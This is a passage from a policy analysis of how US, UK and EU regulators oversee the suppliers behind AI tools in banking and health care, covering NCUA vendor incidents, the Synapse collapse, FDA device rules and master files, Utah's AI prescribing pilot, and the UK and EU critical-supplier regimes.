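The agency's figures show how much credit unions depend on suppliers. Since September 2023, credit unions have had to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. In the first year they reported 1,072, of which 742, or 69%, involved a third party, according to CU Times' *NCUA Board Meeting* (2024). The Virginia Credit Union League reported an earlier count of 892 incidents in the first seven months, 73% of them involving a third party. If the two counts are consistent, third parties were involved in only about half of the incidents reported in the rest of the year. The share may vary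 because a single failure at a supplier can cause dozens of credit unions to file reports.

In one such failure, a ransomware attack on a vendor's vendor disrupted 60 credit unions, and the NCUA said that its lack of power over vendors had seriously hampered its response. Like the model developer in the loan example, the company at fault was two steps from the lenders and had no contract with them. But unlike a ransomware attack, which becomes obvious within hours, a biased model can go on working for years without anyone noticing the bias.

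These figures show that credit unions depend on their suppliers, but not that examinations would have prevented the incidents. Showing that would require a comparison with the rate of supplier failures at banks of similar size, counted in the same way. Even that comparison could understate the benefit of examinations, because companies that serve both banks and credit unions may already be safer as a result of being examined by the banking agencies. NCUA's *2026 Cybersecurity and Credit Union System Resilience Report* (2026) counts 588 incidents in the year to April 2026, down from the earlier total, none of which threatened the system as a whole. Credit unions seem to have become no less dependent on suppliers over that time, so the fall is a reason to be cautious about blaming the earlier total on NCUA's lack of power to examine suppliers.

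GAO's enforcement figures are also inconclusive. Between fiscal year 2020 and GAO's 2025 report, the OCC issued 17 formal findings telling banks to correct problems with AI, while the NCUA issued one comparable document and one warning letter. The letter concerned a program that approved loans instantly without steps such as verifying income. But the agencies directed these actions at lenders, which both can already supervise, and large banks use more AI.

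Credit unions' own trade group, NAFCU, opposed restoring the power. Its *NCUA Third-Party Vendor Authority* argued that credit unions and their members would pay for the examinations, and that other agencies already collect the information and can share it. The second argument is weak for a supplier that serves only credit unions, since no banking agency has reason to examine it. It is much stronger for a model developer, because the same model may underlie products at both banks and credit unions. One good examination could then serve both regulators, though none is known to exist yet.

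### Having the power and using it

In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC also narrowed their supervision, telling examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop recent limits on criticising banks, warning that the limits could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). However, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes 2026) reported in October that banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks. Regulators will presumably address a threat to the whole banking system under either policy, but they can more easily put off a fault that denies some applicants a loan and costs the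 bank almost nothing.

The collapse of Synapse Financial Technologies in 2024 shows what can happen when regulators have power over a supply chain and use it late. Synapse connected financial apps, which had customers but no banking licence, to banks that could hold the customers' money. The banks pooled the deposits, and Synapse kept the records of how much belonged to each person. It filed for bankruptcy in April. In May the banks lost access to its systems, and more than 100,000 people could not get at about $265 million. The court-appointed trustee, Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the FDIC, estimated that the banks held between $65 million and $96 million less than customers were owed. Federal deposit insurance did not cover the shortfall because it pays out when a bank fails, and no bank had failed.

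Supervisors had at least two ways to intervene earlier. They could have required the partner banks to keep their own copy of the customer records and check it against the cash every day. They could probably also have examined Synapse's record-keeping under the Bank Service Company Act, which explicitly mentions bookkeeping. Synapse might have disputed their authority to do so for some accounts, since it had moved many customers into a programme run by its brokerage arm, which answered to securities regulators.

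Regulators supervised the banks. In January 2024, the FDIC reached a consent order with one of Synapse's partners, Lineage Bank, requiring it to manage its financial-technology partnerships better. Federal Reserve examiners had found in 2023 that another partner, Evolve Bank & Trust, lacked effective controls over such partnerships, but the Federal Reserve did not issue a public order against Evolve until June 2024, after customers had lost access to their money. The Federal Reserve said the order was independent of Synapse's bankruptcy. No public record shows that any agency had examined Synapse itself.

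This looks mostly like a failure to act. The banks had the duty, Synapse had the records, and the agencies had full power over the banks and probably a good deal over Synapse. An examination might still have missed the problem, since examiners visit only occasionally and the books could have gone wrong between visits. But adding up customer balances and comparing the total with the cash in the bank is about as simple as a supervisory check can be, and no equally simple check exists for a general-purpose model.

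In response, the FDIC proposed in September 2024 that banks keep accurate records of who owns the money in pooled accounts and reconcile them daily, even when another company maintains the records. This would give the missing information to the bank, which has the duty. A bank can hold and correct a copy of a ledger, but it usually can't hold a copy of an AI developer's training data and couldn't use one to repair the model.

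## US health care: regulating the product but not the model inside it

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, can keep a product off the market until the maker shows that it works, a power that bank regulators mostly lack. The FDA uses this power on finished products. A model developer normally needs no FDA approval, even when another company builds a diagnostic tool on its model.

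### When software counts as a medical device

Whether software is a device depends mainly on its intended use. Federal law defines a device, roughly, as an article intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its outside advisers, explains that a company's claims, design choices and distribution methods can all be evidence of intended use. Congress has excluded some software from the definition, including tools for hospital administration and wellness apps unrelated to disease. FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk devices, such as certain apps that send reminders to patients with chronic conditions.

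The hospital's clinical-notes tool is near the boundary between administrative software and a medical device. Summarising a consultation is probably administrative work, but FDA pointed out that such a tool might hallucinate a diagnosis that nobody had raised. The company never intended that, so a test based on intention is awkward to apply. For software that advises doctors, the boundary depends partly on whether the software supports a professional's judgment or replaces it, according to the account of FDA's updated guidance in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

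Most general-purpose models fall outside the definition of a medical device because their developers don't intend them for medical use. A company that builds a medical application on such a model does intend that use, so it becomes the device's manufacturer and is responsible for the whole product, including the model. A developer that advertised its model for diagnosing patients would presumably have a harder time arguing that the model isn't a device.

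### What the maker of a diagnostic tool can and cannot show

Suppose a company builds a tool for emergency departments that uses a general-purpose model through the developer's API. The tool reads a patient's symptoms, history and blood results and lists the most likely diagnoses. The FDA would normally review such a tool before it is sold. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, the most demanding route. A device of low to moderate risk can go through the 510(k) process if a comparable device is already on the market, or through a De Novo request if there is none.

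FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed the evidence for these products in November 2024. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), members wanted to see sensitivity (the share of sick patients the tool identifies), specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), hallucination rates, and results for different groups of patients. The maker can measure all of these without examining the model's internals. If the model has learned to attribute women's chest pain to anxiety, pairs of test cases that differ only in the patient's sex should expose it, much as the bank's paired loan files would.

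The manufacturer will have more trouble describing the model itself, and FDA accepts that it may struggle to learn about the model's architecture, training methods and data. Not knowing the training data can undermine even the tests the manufacturer is able to run, because a model trained on the test cases may score well without being good at diagnosis. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA applications, notes that the agency now lists this contamination among the problems with public benchmarks. Writing new cases or using recent patient records mostly avoids it but costs more.

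The model's developer may not have the answers either. FDA noted in its 2024 briefing that training datasets for these models are so large that developers typically cannot know everything in them. The product's maker would learn more from full disclosure, but might still not learn why the model misreads chest pain in women.

There is very little experience with generative AI in regulated medical devices. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics counts one narrow exception, a clinician-supervised product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. In that product, a language model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol controls everything else. The two accounts may differ only over whether the conversation counts as the regulated part.

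### When the developer updates or withdraws the model

As of late 2024, FDA had never authorised an AI device whose model continued to change after sale, so the diagnostic tool would almost certainly have to use a fixed version of the model. If an update could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the device maker may have to return to FDA before selling the changed product, whereas a bank can retest its loan tool after an update and keep using it.

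A device maker can avoid some of these FDA reviews with a predetermined change control plan, in which FDA agrees in advance to certain changes and the tests for them. This suits changes the maker plans itself. When the model's developer makes the update, the maker can commit to a set of tests beforehand, but it can't describe a change it doesn't know about. FDA has asked for comments on how manufacturers could detect and respond to these updates, including through contracts and technical controls.

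An unannounced update is worse. To catch one, Innolitics proposed in 2024 that makers rerun a fixed set of cases every night. That would probably reveal a general decline in accuracy, but if the set contained only two cases of a rare disease, the tool could get much worse at diagnosing it without anyone noticing. The rules have a gap too. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a post on a law firm's blog, points out that under the quality rules a design change triggers new checks after release, but a generative AI product's performance may drift without any distinct change.

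If the developer retires the version, the device maker has to move to another model and may need a new clearance. A hospital could lose a working tool in the meantime. An open-weight model would avoid this problem because the device maker keeps its own copy, but the maker would then have to maintain it. Under FDA's older guidance on off-the-shelf software, the manufacturer "gives up software life cycle control, but still bears the responsibility" for the device.

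### Component makers and the quality rules

Manufacturers of medical devices must run a quality system covering design, production and complaints. When FDA replaced its old quality regulation on February 2, 2026, it kept a long-standing exemption for companies that make parts. The current rules, in eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), "do not apply to manufacturers of components or parts", although FDA encourages those companies to consider them. Jones Day's *FDA's Final Device Manufacturing Rule* (2024) notes that FDA declined to extend the rules to component makers, but that customers can impose the same standards on them by contract.

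The definition of a component includes software, so a model that the maker installs in its device probably qualifies. A model that stays on the developer's servers is less clearly a component, because the definition covers things intended for inclusion in the "finished, packaged, and labeled device". The quality rules don't apply to the developer in either case, because the exemption covers component makers, and a developer whose model isn't a component has made neither a device nor a part of one.

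FDA's medical device regulation requires manufacturers to control what they buy. It adopts an international standard, ISO 13485, under which they must choose suppliers according to the risk the purchased products bring, specify what they are buying and check what they receive. Where applicable, they must also get the supplier's written agreement to give notice before making significant changes. FDA may take action against a manufacturer that breaks these rules. A model developer can refuse to promise notice without breaking them, though it may still be sued if someone is hurt.

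The exemption for component suppliers makes sense for a surgical screw. The device manufacturer can specify the alloy, measure a sample from each batch and switch suppliers if the screws are poor. A supplier that sells mostly to device makers also wants to keep them happy. No comparable specification exists for a language model, tests cover only some of what it might do, and health care is one of many markets for its developer. The exemption's long history with ordinary parts is therefore weak evidence that it will work for models. Device makers are in a similar position to banks with their suppliers, except that FDA can refuse to let the product be sold.

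If FDA refuses to authorize a diagnostic tool because of a fault that only the model's developer can repair, the developer loses a sale, which could give it a reason to make the repair. But the maker of one diagnostic tool is probably too small a customer for a large developer to care much.

Part of the gap in authority results from FDA's own choice. The statutory definition of a device includes components with a medical purpose, so the agency could presumably narrow the exemption for companies that make parts specifically for devices. A general-purpose model is a harder case, and FDA might need Congress to act.

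### Confidential files that nobody has to submit

FDA already lets a supplier submit confidential information about its product in a master file, without showing it to customers. The supplier then gives each customer a letter authorising FDA to consult the file when reviewing that customer's device. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a partner at the firm, compares this to a gelatin capsule company that will give its recipe to the regulator but not to a drug maker.

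A supplier that files a master file takes on some obligations. According to FDA's *Device Master Files*, it must notify customers before changing its product or operations, and it can't withdraw its authorisation once FDA has approved a device that relies on the file. FDA may also inspect the supplier's facilities while reviewing a customer's application. For the diagnostic tool, a master file could provide advance notice of updates and some scrutiny of the developer, which the quality rules don't provide.

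In August 2026 FDA suggested a version of these files for general-purpose models. According to Innolitics, the agency would like them to cover a model's architecture, the sources of its training data, known failures in health care, test results for different groups of people, and commitments to give notice of updates. Filing would be voluntary and wouldn't mean that the model was approved for any use. The device maker would still have to prove that its device was safe and effective.

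No model developer is publicly known to have submitted a master file, though one could have done so in confidence. Innolitics says that FDA staff suggested the idea during one of its consultations in 2024. The agency acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Filing might win a developer more medical customers, but it would also bring possible inspections and duties to give notice, and those customers may be a small part of its revenue. FDA could strengthen the incentive by treating device makers' applications more sceptically when no master file supports them, though this would put pressure on developers only indirectly, through the device makers.

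Even if FDA had a good file, the maker would be responsible for the tool's safety without having the information in that file. If the tool began missing heart attacks in women, the maker would still have to ask the developer what had gone wrong.

### What FDA's advisers recommended

At the 2024 meeting, the advisory committee wanted manufacturers to provide information about a bought-in model's training data "to the extent possible". Where they could not, the committee thought monitoring after sale would be particularly important. It also said that manufacturers, hospitals and health professionals should share responsibility for these devices. It did not include model developers, which is strange because so much of the discussion was about facts that only they might have.

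A year later the committee considered a hypothetical therapy device for depression, built on a large language model. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that several members thought users might benefit from information about the underlying model. However, the device's maker can only put on a label what it knows about that model. The chair also said at the start that the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). That left out the general chatbots that many people already ask about their health.

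FDA followed these meetings with a discussion paper on August 18, 2026. The paper's approach would rate each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. An autonomous treatment for stroke would therefore need stronger evidence than advice about poison ivy. As Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains, the maker would have to evaluate the finished device, not the model on its own. FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

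That trade would help makers who can't get information from a developer. But monitoring detects a fault after it has already affected patients, so it seems better suited to frequent, minor errors than to rare, serious ones such as a missed heart attack. Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal authority and says FDA has been reluctant to make this trade, even though earlier guidance allowed it.

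None of this is policy yet. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not even draft guidance, according to FDA's page for the paper, and it doesn't address whether the agency has the legal authority to act on these ideas. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

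### Getting information to the hospital

Another federal rule, HTI-1, was meant to inform hospitals directly. The health department's office for health information technology issued it in January 2024. It applies to companies that make federally certified health-records software, which almost all US hospitals use. From January 2025, if such a company supplied a predictive tool with its software, it had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, including its intended use, its training data, how the developer had checked it for fairness, and how well it performed.

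The rule covered tools whether or not FDA regarded them as devices. Hospitals could use the information it required to decide whether a tool suited their patients. But the records company, not the developer of a general-purpose model, was responsible for providing this information. The company could mark some items as unavailable, such as results from testing at other hospitals, but not information about the training data. If it built a tool on a model bought from another developer, it would have to get that information from the developer or describe the data very loosely.

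In December 2025 the same office proposed removing these disclosures, often called model cards, as part of a broader deregulatory rule, HTI-5. It took comments until February 27, 2026. Only a final rule would end the duty to disclose. Hospitals would then have to negotiate for the same information in their contracts, and a large teaching hospital would probably get more of it than a small rural one.

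### Watching the product at work in Utah

Utah is overseeing an AI product at the point where patients use it. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), an article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot that began on October 5. Nolla Health's AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review decisions for the next 400 patients after they are made, then check a weekly sample.

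The early reviews should catch common mistakes, such as ignoring an allergy the patient has mentioned, but they are much less likely to catch rare ones. If the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in a thousand, the chance that at least one case appears is about 10% among the first 100 patients and about 39% among the first 500. A fault confined to a small group would be even harder to find. For example, if 5% of the patients had very dark skin, the first 500 would include only about 25 of them.

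The reviews also reveal little about the cause of a mistake. Suppose the product uses another company's model and begins to underestimate the severity of acne on dark skin. The physician would see unsuitable prescriptions, but not whether the model, Nolla's instructions or the patient's information caused them. Utah could protect its own patients by narrowing the list of treatments or stopping the pilot, but it would still need the developer's help to find a fault in the model. Other products using that model would continue unchanged unless Utah shared what it had learned.

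Another weakness of the schedule is that it loosens as the number of patients grows, even though an update to the underlying model could make the first 500 results a poor guide to the next 500. Restarting the full reviews after any important update would be sensible, but the state would need to know when updates happened, and that depends on the developer telling Nolla.

### Should regulators approve the model itself?

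If so many problems originate with the developer, regulators could require something like FDA approval for the model. *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, proposed a federal agency with the power to approve certain algorithms before they are sold. *Safe before sale* (2023), a report by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, developed the idea for general-purpose models. It drew on how the FDA regulates high-risk devices and proposed that developers should have to prove to a regulator that their models are safe. The regulator could demand evidence, withhold approval and continue to monitor the models after release.

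The proposal is attractive because it gives the duty to the company with most of the information. One examination could also serve every product built on the model, and a regulator could require developers to report updates instead of hoping they do so voluntarily.

The FDA's method depends on a product's intended use. Its reviewers can judge a heart drug because they know which patients will take it and what it should do for them. They can't calculate the sensitivity of a general-purpose model, because sensitivity is measured for a specific condition in a specific group of patients. A model might be safe enough to summarise hospital policies but far too unreliable to diagnose chest pain. Approval of a general-purpose model could even do harm if a hospital took it as a sign that the model was ready for medical work.

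Timing is also a problem, because developers release new versions so often that a long review might finish shortly before they retire the model. A regulator could exempt minor updates, but it would need a way to recognise them, and a change that looks minor in general tests might matter a great deal to one medical product.

Stein and Dunlop's case is strongest for dangers that don't depend on a particular use, such as help with making weapons, which no review of a diagnostic tool would address. A narrower duty would probably give hospitals much of the benefit. The law could require developers to disclose what they know about training data and medical failures, keep old versions available for a reasonable time, and give notice before changing their models. FDA has already described most of this in its proposal for master files, but it hasn't proposed requiring anyone to submit one.

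## UK and EU finance: direct oversight of critical technology suppliers

When many banks depend on one technology company, financial authorities in the UK and the EU can designate it as critical and oversee it directly. The FDA, by contrast, has to wait for model developers to file information voluntarily. US bank examiners can already examine work that banks outsource to a supplier, but the British and European authorities name specific companies, which then have continuing legal duties. By early December 2026, neither the UK nor the EU had designated a company whose main business is training AI models. Legislators designed both regimes mainly for suppliers whose service stops working, not for those whose service runs normally but gives biased answers.

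### Designation in Britain

The British regime grew out of worries about cloud computing. In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that growing reliance on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly. The Treasury repeated the warning in *Critical third parties to the finance sector* (2022) and explained why it wanted new powers. Parliament granted them in 2023, and the regulators' detailed rules took effect in January 2025. The first designations followed on 13 July 2026, five years after the original warning, which is a long time in AI development.

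The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, generally on the regulators' recommendation and after consulting the supplier. According to The Regulatory Review's *U.K. Moves to Tighten Regulation of Financial Sector* (2025), the legal test is whether disruption or failure of the supplier's services might "threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the U.K. financial system". The Treasury must consider how much essential financial work depends on those services and how many firms buy them.

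Three regulators then oversee the supplier jointly. The Bank of England supervises payment and clearing systems, and its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat their customers. The three have written matching rules, so suppliers should not face conflicting demands.

Under those rules, a supplier must manage the risks to its critical services, including risks from its own suppliers and from changes to its technology. Every year it must test whether it could keep those services running through a severe but plausible disruption. It must rehearse its incident plan with some of its financial customers. After a serious incident, it must send the regulators and the affected firms an initial report, then updates and a final report. It must assess its own compliance in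 writing within three months of designation and annually after that, so the first four suppliers' initial assessments were due in October 2026.

The regulators don't have to rely on a supplier's self-assessment. They can demand information and, as Claims Journal (2024) describes, ask for a "section 166" report, a kind of review that financial firms already undergo. They can also order a supplier to take a particular step. If it breaks the rules, they can publicise the failure and, as a last resort, ban it from serving financial firms. Banning a big cloud company would cause the disruption that the regime exists to prevent, so the regulators would probably be very reluctant to do it.

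The first four designated suppliers are the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Several also sell access to general-purpose models through their clouds, so a bank may already reach its model through a designated supplier. This gives the regulators only limited power over the model. According to the government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), oversight covers only the systemic services supplied to the financial sector, and access to a model may not be one of them. Each designation also applies to a particular legal entity. Google's is Google Cloud EMEA Limited, which sells cloud services, while another part of Google trains its models. The regulators could ask the cloud company how it manages its dependence on a model developer, but they would have no direct authority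 over the developer.

In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the government to designate critical AI and cloud providers. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed the July designations but thought the government might also need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows. The government can do this under the existing law, which applies to any technology and sets no limit on the number of suppliers.

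### How the EU oversees a critical supplier

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Most of it regulates financial firms, which must keep a register of their technology contracts, including important subcontractors behind the services that support their critical work. Three EU authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, use these registers to identify critical suppliers. Together, the registers could show that dozens of banks with different application builders all depend on the same model developer.

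The authorities consider how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, and how important its financial customers are. They also look at how far those customers rely on it for critical functions and how hard it would be to replace. Reliance through a subcontractor counts, so a developer could qualify without a contract with any bank.

A bank strengthens the case for designating a model's developer much more if it can't process loan applications without the model than if it only uses a chatbot to tidy up emails. Whether the model can be replaced is harder to judge. An application builder can often connect its product to another model quickly, but instructions written for the old model may work badly with the new one, and the bank has to repeat its tests.

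Once the authorities have designated a supplier, they appoint one of themselves as its lead overseer, choosing the one whose sector accounts for the largest share of assets among the supplier's financial customers. The lead overseer can demand documents, investigate the supplier and inspect its premises. If the supplier refuses, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The total penalty is therefore at most about 0.5% of a year's turnover, which a developer might accept to avoid revealing how it trains its models.

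The lead overseer can also recommend changes, but these do not bind the supplier. The supplier has 60 days to say it will follow them or explain why it won't, and the overseer can publicise an inadequate answer. After that, the authorities have to act through the supplier's customers. National supervisors can order banks to suspend their use of the service or, as a last resort, end their contracts. This threat looks more credible against a model developer than against a cloud company, because a bank can usually change models faster than it can move all its records. But a developer whose model is easy to replace is also less likely to meet the test for designation.

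DORA also bars financial firms from using a critical supplier from outside the EU unless the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation. This gives the authorities a local company to deal with, although the people who trained the model may still be in California. In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers, including IBM, Bloomberg, SAP and all four of the groups that Britain later chose. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) noted that the list included some EU subsidiaries but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

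The British regulators and the three EU authorities signed a memorandum of understanding in January 2026 because their regimes cover many of the same companies. The memorandum is meant to support coordination and information sharing, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). If a cloud company reports a failure in Dublin, regulators in London should hear about it sooner. The agreement can help both sides use the legal powers they already have over shared suppliers, but it gives them no power over a developer that neither has designated.

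On 18 November 2026 the European Central Bank published research on AI and financial stability, summarised in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The research found that banks and asset managers could face shared risks from the same technology even when they used it for different tasks. For example, if a bank used a model to score loans and a fund used the same model to choose shares, a failure at the developer would affect both. The ECB researchers called for better data on the use of AI and stronger oversight of critical providers.

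Two weeks later, at a conference in Paris on 2 December, regulators discussed bringing specialist AI developers under DORA. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports a signal that DORA "could eventually reach" these companies. Seyfferth (2026), in *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen*, goes slightly further and writes that supervisors expect it to. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) attributes the change to the financial industry's growing dependence on outside technology suppliers. The authorities would still have to apply DORA's tests to each developer, and their remarks at the conference do not commit them to a date.

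### A model can be available and still be wrong

If Britain and the EU both designated the developer of the model beneath the bank's loan tool, the British designation would not mean that a regulator had checked the model, though the bank's directors might assume it did. The FCA says that designation is different from authorisation, and that oversight covers only the resilience of the services a supplier provides to financial firms. The regulators would be concerned with whether the bank could keep using the model, and might have no view on whether its answers were right.

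The table shows how the two regimes would apply to three problems with the model. Its entries are interpretations of the rules, because the authorities have not yet applied them to a model developer.

| Problem | UK supplier rules | DORA oversight of the supplier | The bank's own duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers fail for a day | Apply | Applies | Have a fallback |
| An update makes the tool misread bank statements at many banks | Probably apply | Probably applies | Notice the errors and correct them or stop using the tool |
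| The model has marked down certain surnames since its release | Probably do not apply | Arguable | Avoid unlawful discrimination |

The faulty update is a borderline case. The British rules require a supplier to manage changes to its technology, and a careless update could break that requirement. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA's board, lists model degradation alongside outages and security breaches as events that could affect every dependent firm at once. The duty to report an incident is less certain to apply. It covers events that seriously disrupt a service or endanger the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of customers' assets, including their data. A tool that misreads a bank statement leaves the statement intact, so a developer could argue that it had nothing to report.

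The surname fault is harder to bring within either regime because it doesn't look like an incident. The argument is stronger under DORA, which requires the lead overseer to examine how a supplier ensures the "security, availability, continuity, scalability and quality" of its services. Biased credit assessments are arguably poor quality. The developer could reply that, in a law about operational resilience, quality means performing as the contract describes, and that it never promised fair lending decisions. Even if the overseer won that argument, it could only recommend that the developer fix the fault.

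The power to demand information may be more useful here than the power to recommend changes. An overseer could ask a designated developer for its bias test results and its records of known faults, if it could connect the request to its oversight duties. It might then learn about the surname problem years before any bank found it. But the overseer would have to know enough about models to ask the right questions, and the bank wouldn't necessarily see the answers.

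The tests for designation also depend on harm to the financial system, and a fault can seriously harm individual applicants without threatening that system. Mills warns that firms with similar models could all withdraw services from the same group of customers. If every lender used the model with the surname fault, some people might be unable to borrow anywhere, but the banks would probably remain stable. If only a few small lenders used the model, its developer would be even less likely to qualify for oversight.

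To deal with the surname fault, British regulators would mostly have to rely on their powers over the bank. (In the EU, the AI Office has separate powers over model developers under the AI Act.) Better reporting might help regulators see when several banks had the same problem. In October 2026 Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said that major incident reporting should cover significant AI failures and near misses, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). A bank can only report a fault it has noticed, so such reporting would work best alongside regular paired tests.

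### When customers ask a chatbot instead

Both regimes assume that a financial firm stands between the developer and the customer. But many people now ask general-purpose chatbots about their money, and there may be no regulated firm involved. This was one of the main concerns of the Mills Review, which the FCA published on 6 July 2026. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, led the review, which drew on 140 written submissions.

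The review found that around 26% of consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, while only 9% use traditional financial advice. The FCA based much of this evidence on an April survey of more than 5,000 people with everyday bank accounts. EconoTimes reports that, when asked about someone who got advice on investment options from a general-purpose tool, only 40% of respondents knew that the person would have no formal route for recourse. In July, the FCA surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were thinking of buying some. About 80% of the less experienced investors in that survey had used AI for help with investing.

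These figures are good evidence that people misunderstand their protection, but weaker evidence of harm, because people can trust a chatbot without losing money by following its advice. Some people who ask a chatbot would otherwise have had no advice, and Mills thinks AI could help them make better decisions.

British financial law regulates activities, so a company generally needs FCA authorisation to carry out a specified activity, such as advising on investments, as a business. Suppose a woman of 58 describes her savings and pension and asks which fund to buy. A human adviser who recommended one would need authorisation and would have to check that it suited her, and she could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, but tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. The FCA might therefore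 have power over only one of two products that give her the same answer. The FDA's reliance on intended use creates a similar problem for medical software.

Fatchett (2026), a solicitor who works in financial services, argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the FCA's reading of the law deserves serious scrutiny, though he acknowledges "genuine legal complications". If a court agreed with him, the FCA would already have had the power it thought it lacked, and some of the apparent gap in its authority would be the result of not using that power.

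Mills wanted the FCA to examine the question within three to six months. It would review how people use general-purpose models for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm might result, and how the existing legal tests apply to chatbot conversations. The FCA would then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to move the regulatory perimeter, or make no change.

For the longer term, Mills suggested that the FCA consider asking for stronger powers under three laws. The first is the critical third parties regime, which Mills describes as "currently restricted to systemic issues". Widening it matters most for the loan tool, because the FCA might then be able to deal with a developer whose model treats borrowers unfairly but does not endanger the financial system. The second is the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury regulate an activity without requiring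 every company that does it to be fully authorised. This seems better suited to chatbots that give financial advice. The third is the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. The Competition and Markets Authority already has powers under this Act, and Mills thought that the FCA and other sector regulators should have direct powers under it too.

The review also recommended that the FCA build its own ability to assess AI models, so that it would not depend entirely on what developers and banks tell it. The FCA would work with both and would not certify models. This could help with the surname fault even without a new law, but presumably only if developers chose to cooperate.

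### The case for keeping the present rules

Despite these proposals, Mills concluded that the overall framework was sound and did not need replacing. Activity-based rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, so a bank that gives advice through a chatbot faces the same tests as one that gives it in a branch. Responsibility also stays with the firm under the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for their areas of the business. Respondents to the review wanted clearer guidance on how to comply. They did not ask for changes to this system, and no firm wanted a different model of accountability for senior managers.

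There is a good argument for holding the bank fully responsible for the loan tool. The bank has a strong reason to test it, and a customer knows whom to blame. If the regulators also oversaw the developer, the bank might test less carefully because it believed someone else had done the work. The government and the regulators have tried to prevent this by repeatedly saying that designation does not reduce a financial firm's own duties.

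Even if a bank follows these rules, the model may have a fault that the bank can't fix. A senior manager has to take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches, which for the loan tool might include paired tests, human review and a plan for switching it off. If the manager does all this and the tests still miss a rare form of bias, the manager may have done everything the law could fairly require. But the model would continue to treat some applicants unfairly, and its developer would have no duty to the FCA to find out why. The Mills review recognises that firms and individuals remain accountable even for model behaviour they can't directly control, and expects this to become a more serious problem as firms let AI systems act with less human involvement.

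So far the FCA has been cautious. In a speech on 19 October, Rusu said the regulator was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work. According to EconoTimes, she also asked the companies behind general-purpose chatbots to attach "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to answers about money. A disclaimer could correct the mistaken belief that the FCA regulates the answer, but it would not improve the answer. The FCA set no deadline, and since it considers these companies outside its remit, it would struggle to make them comply.

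As of early December 2026, the FCA does not appear to have published the results of a perimeter review, though Mills's six-month limit runs until 6 January 2027. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, ruled out pressing for new legislation on AI. Because the Treasury sets the perimeter by law, her statement makes new guidance or no change the more likely outcome. Neither would give the FCA power over the developer of the model used in the bank's loan tool.

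## The EU AI Act: separate duties for model developers and application builders

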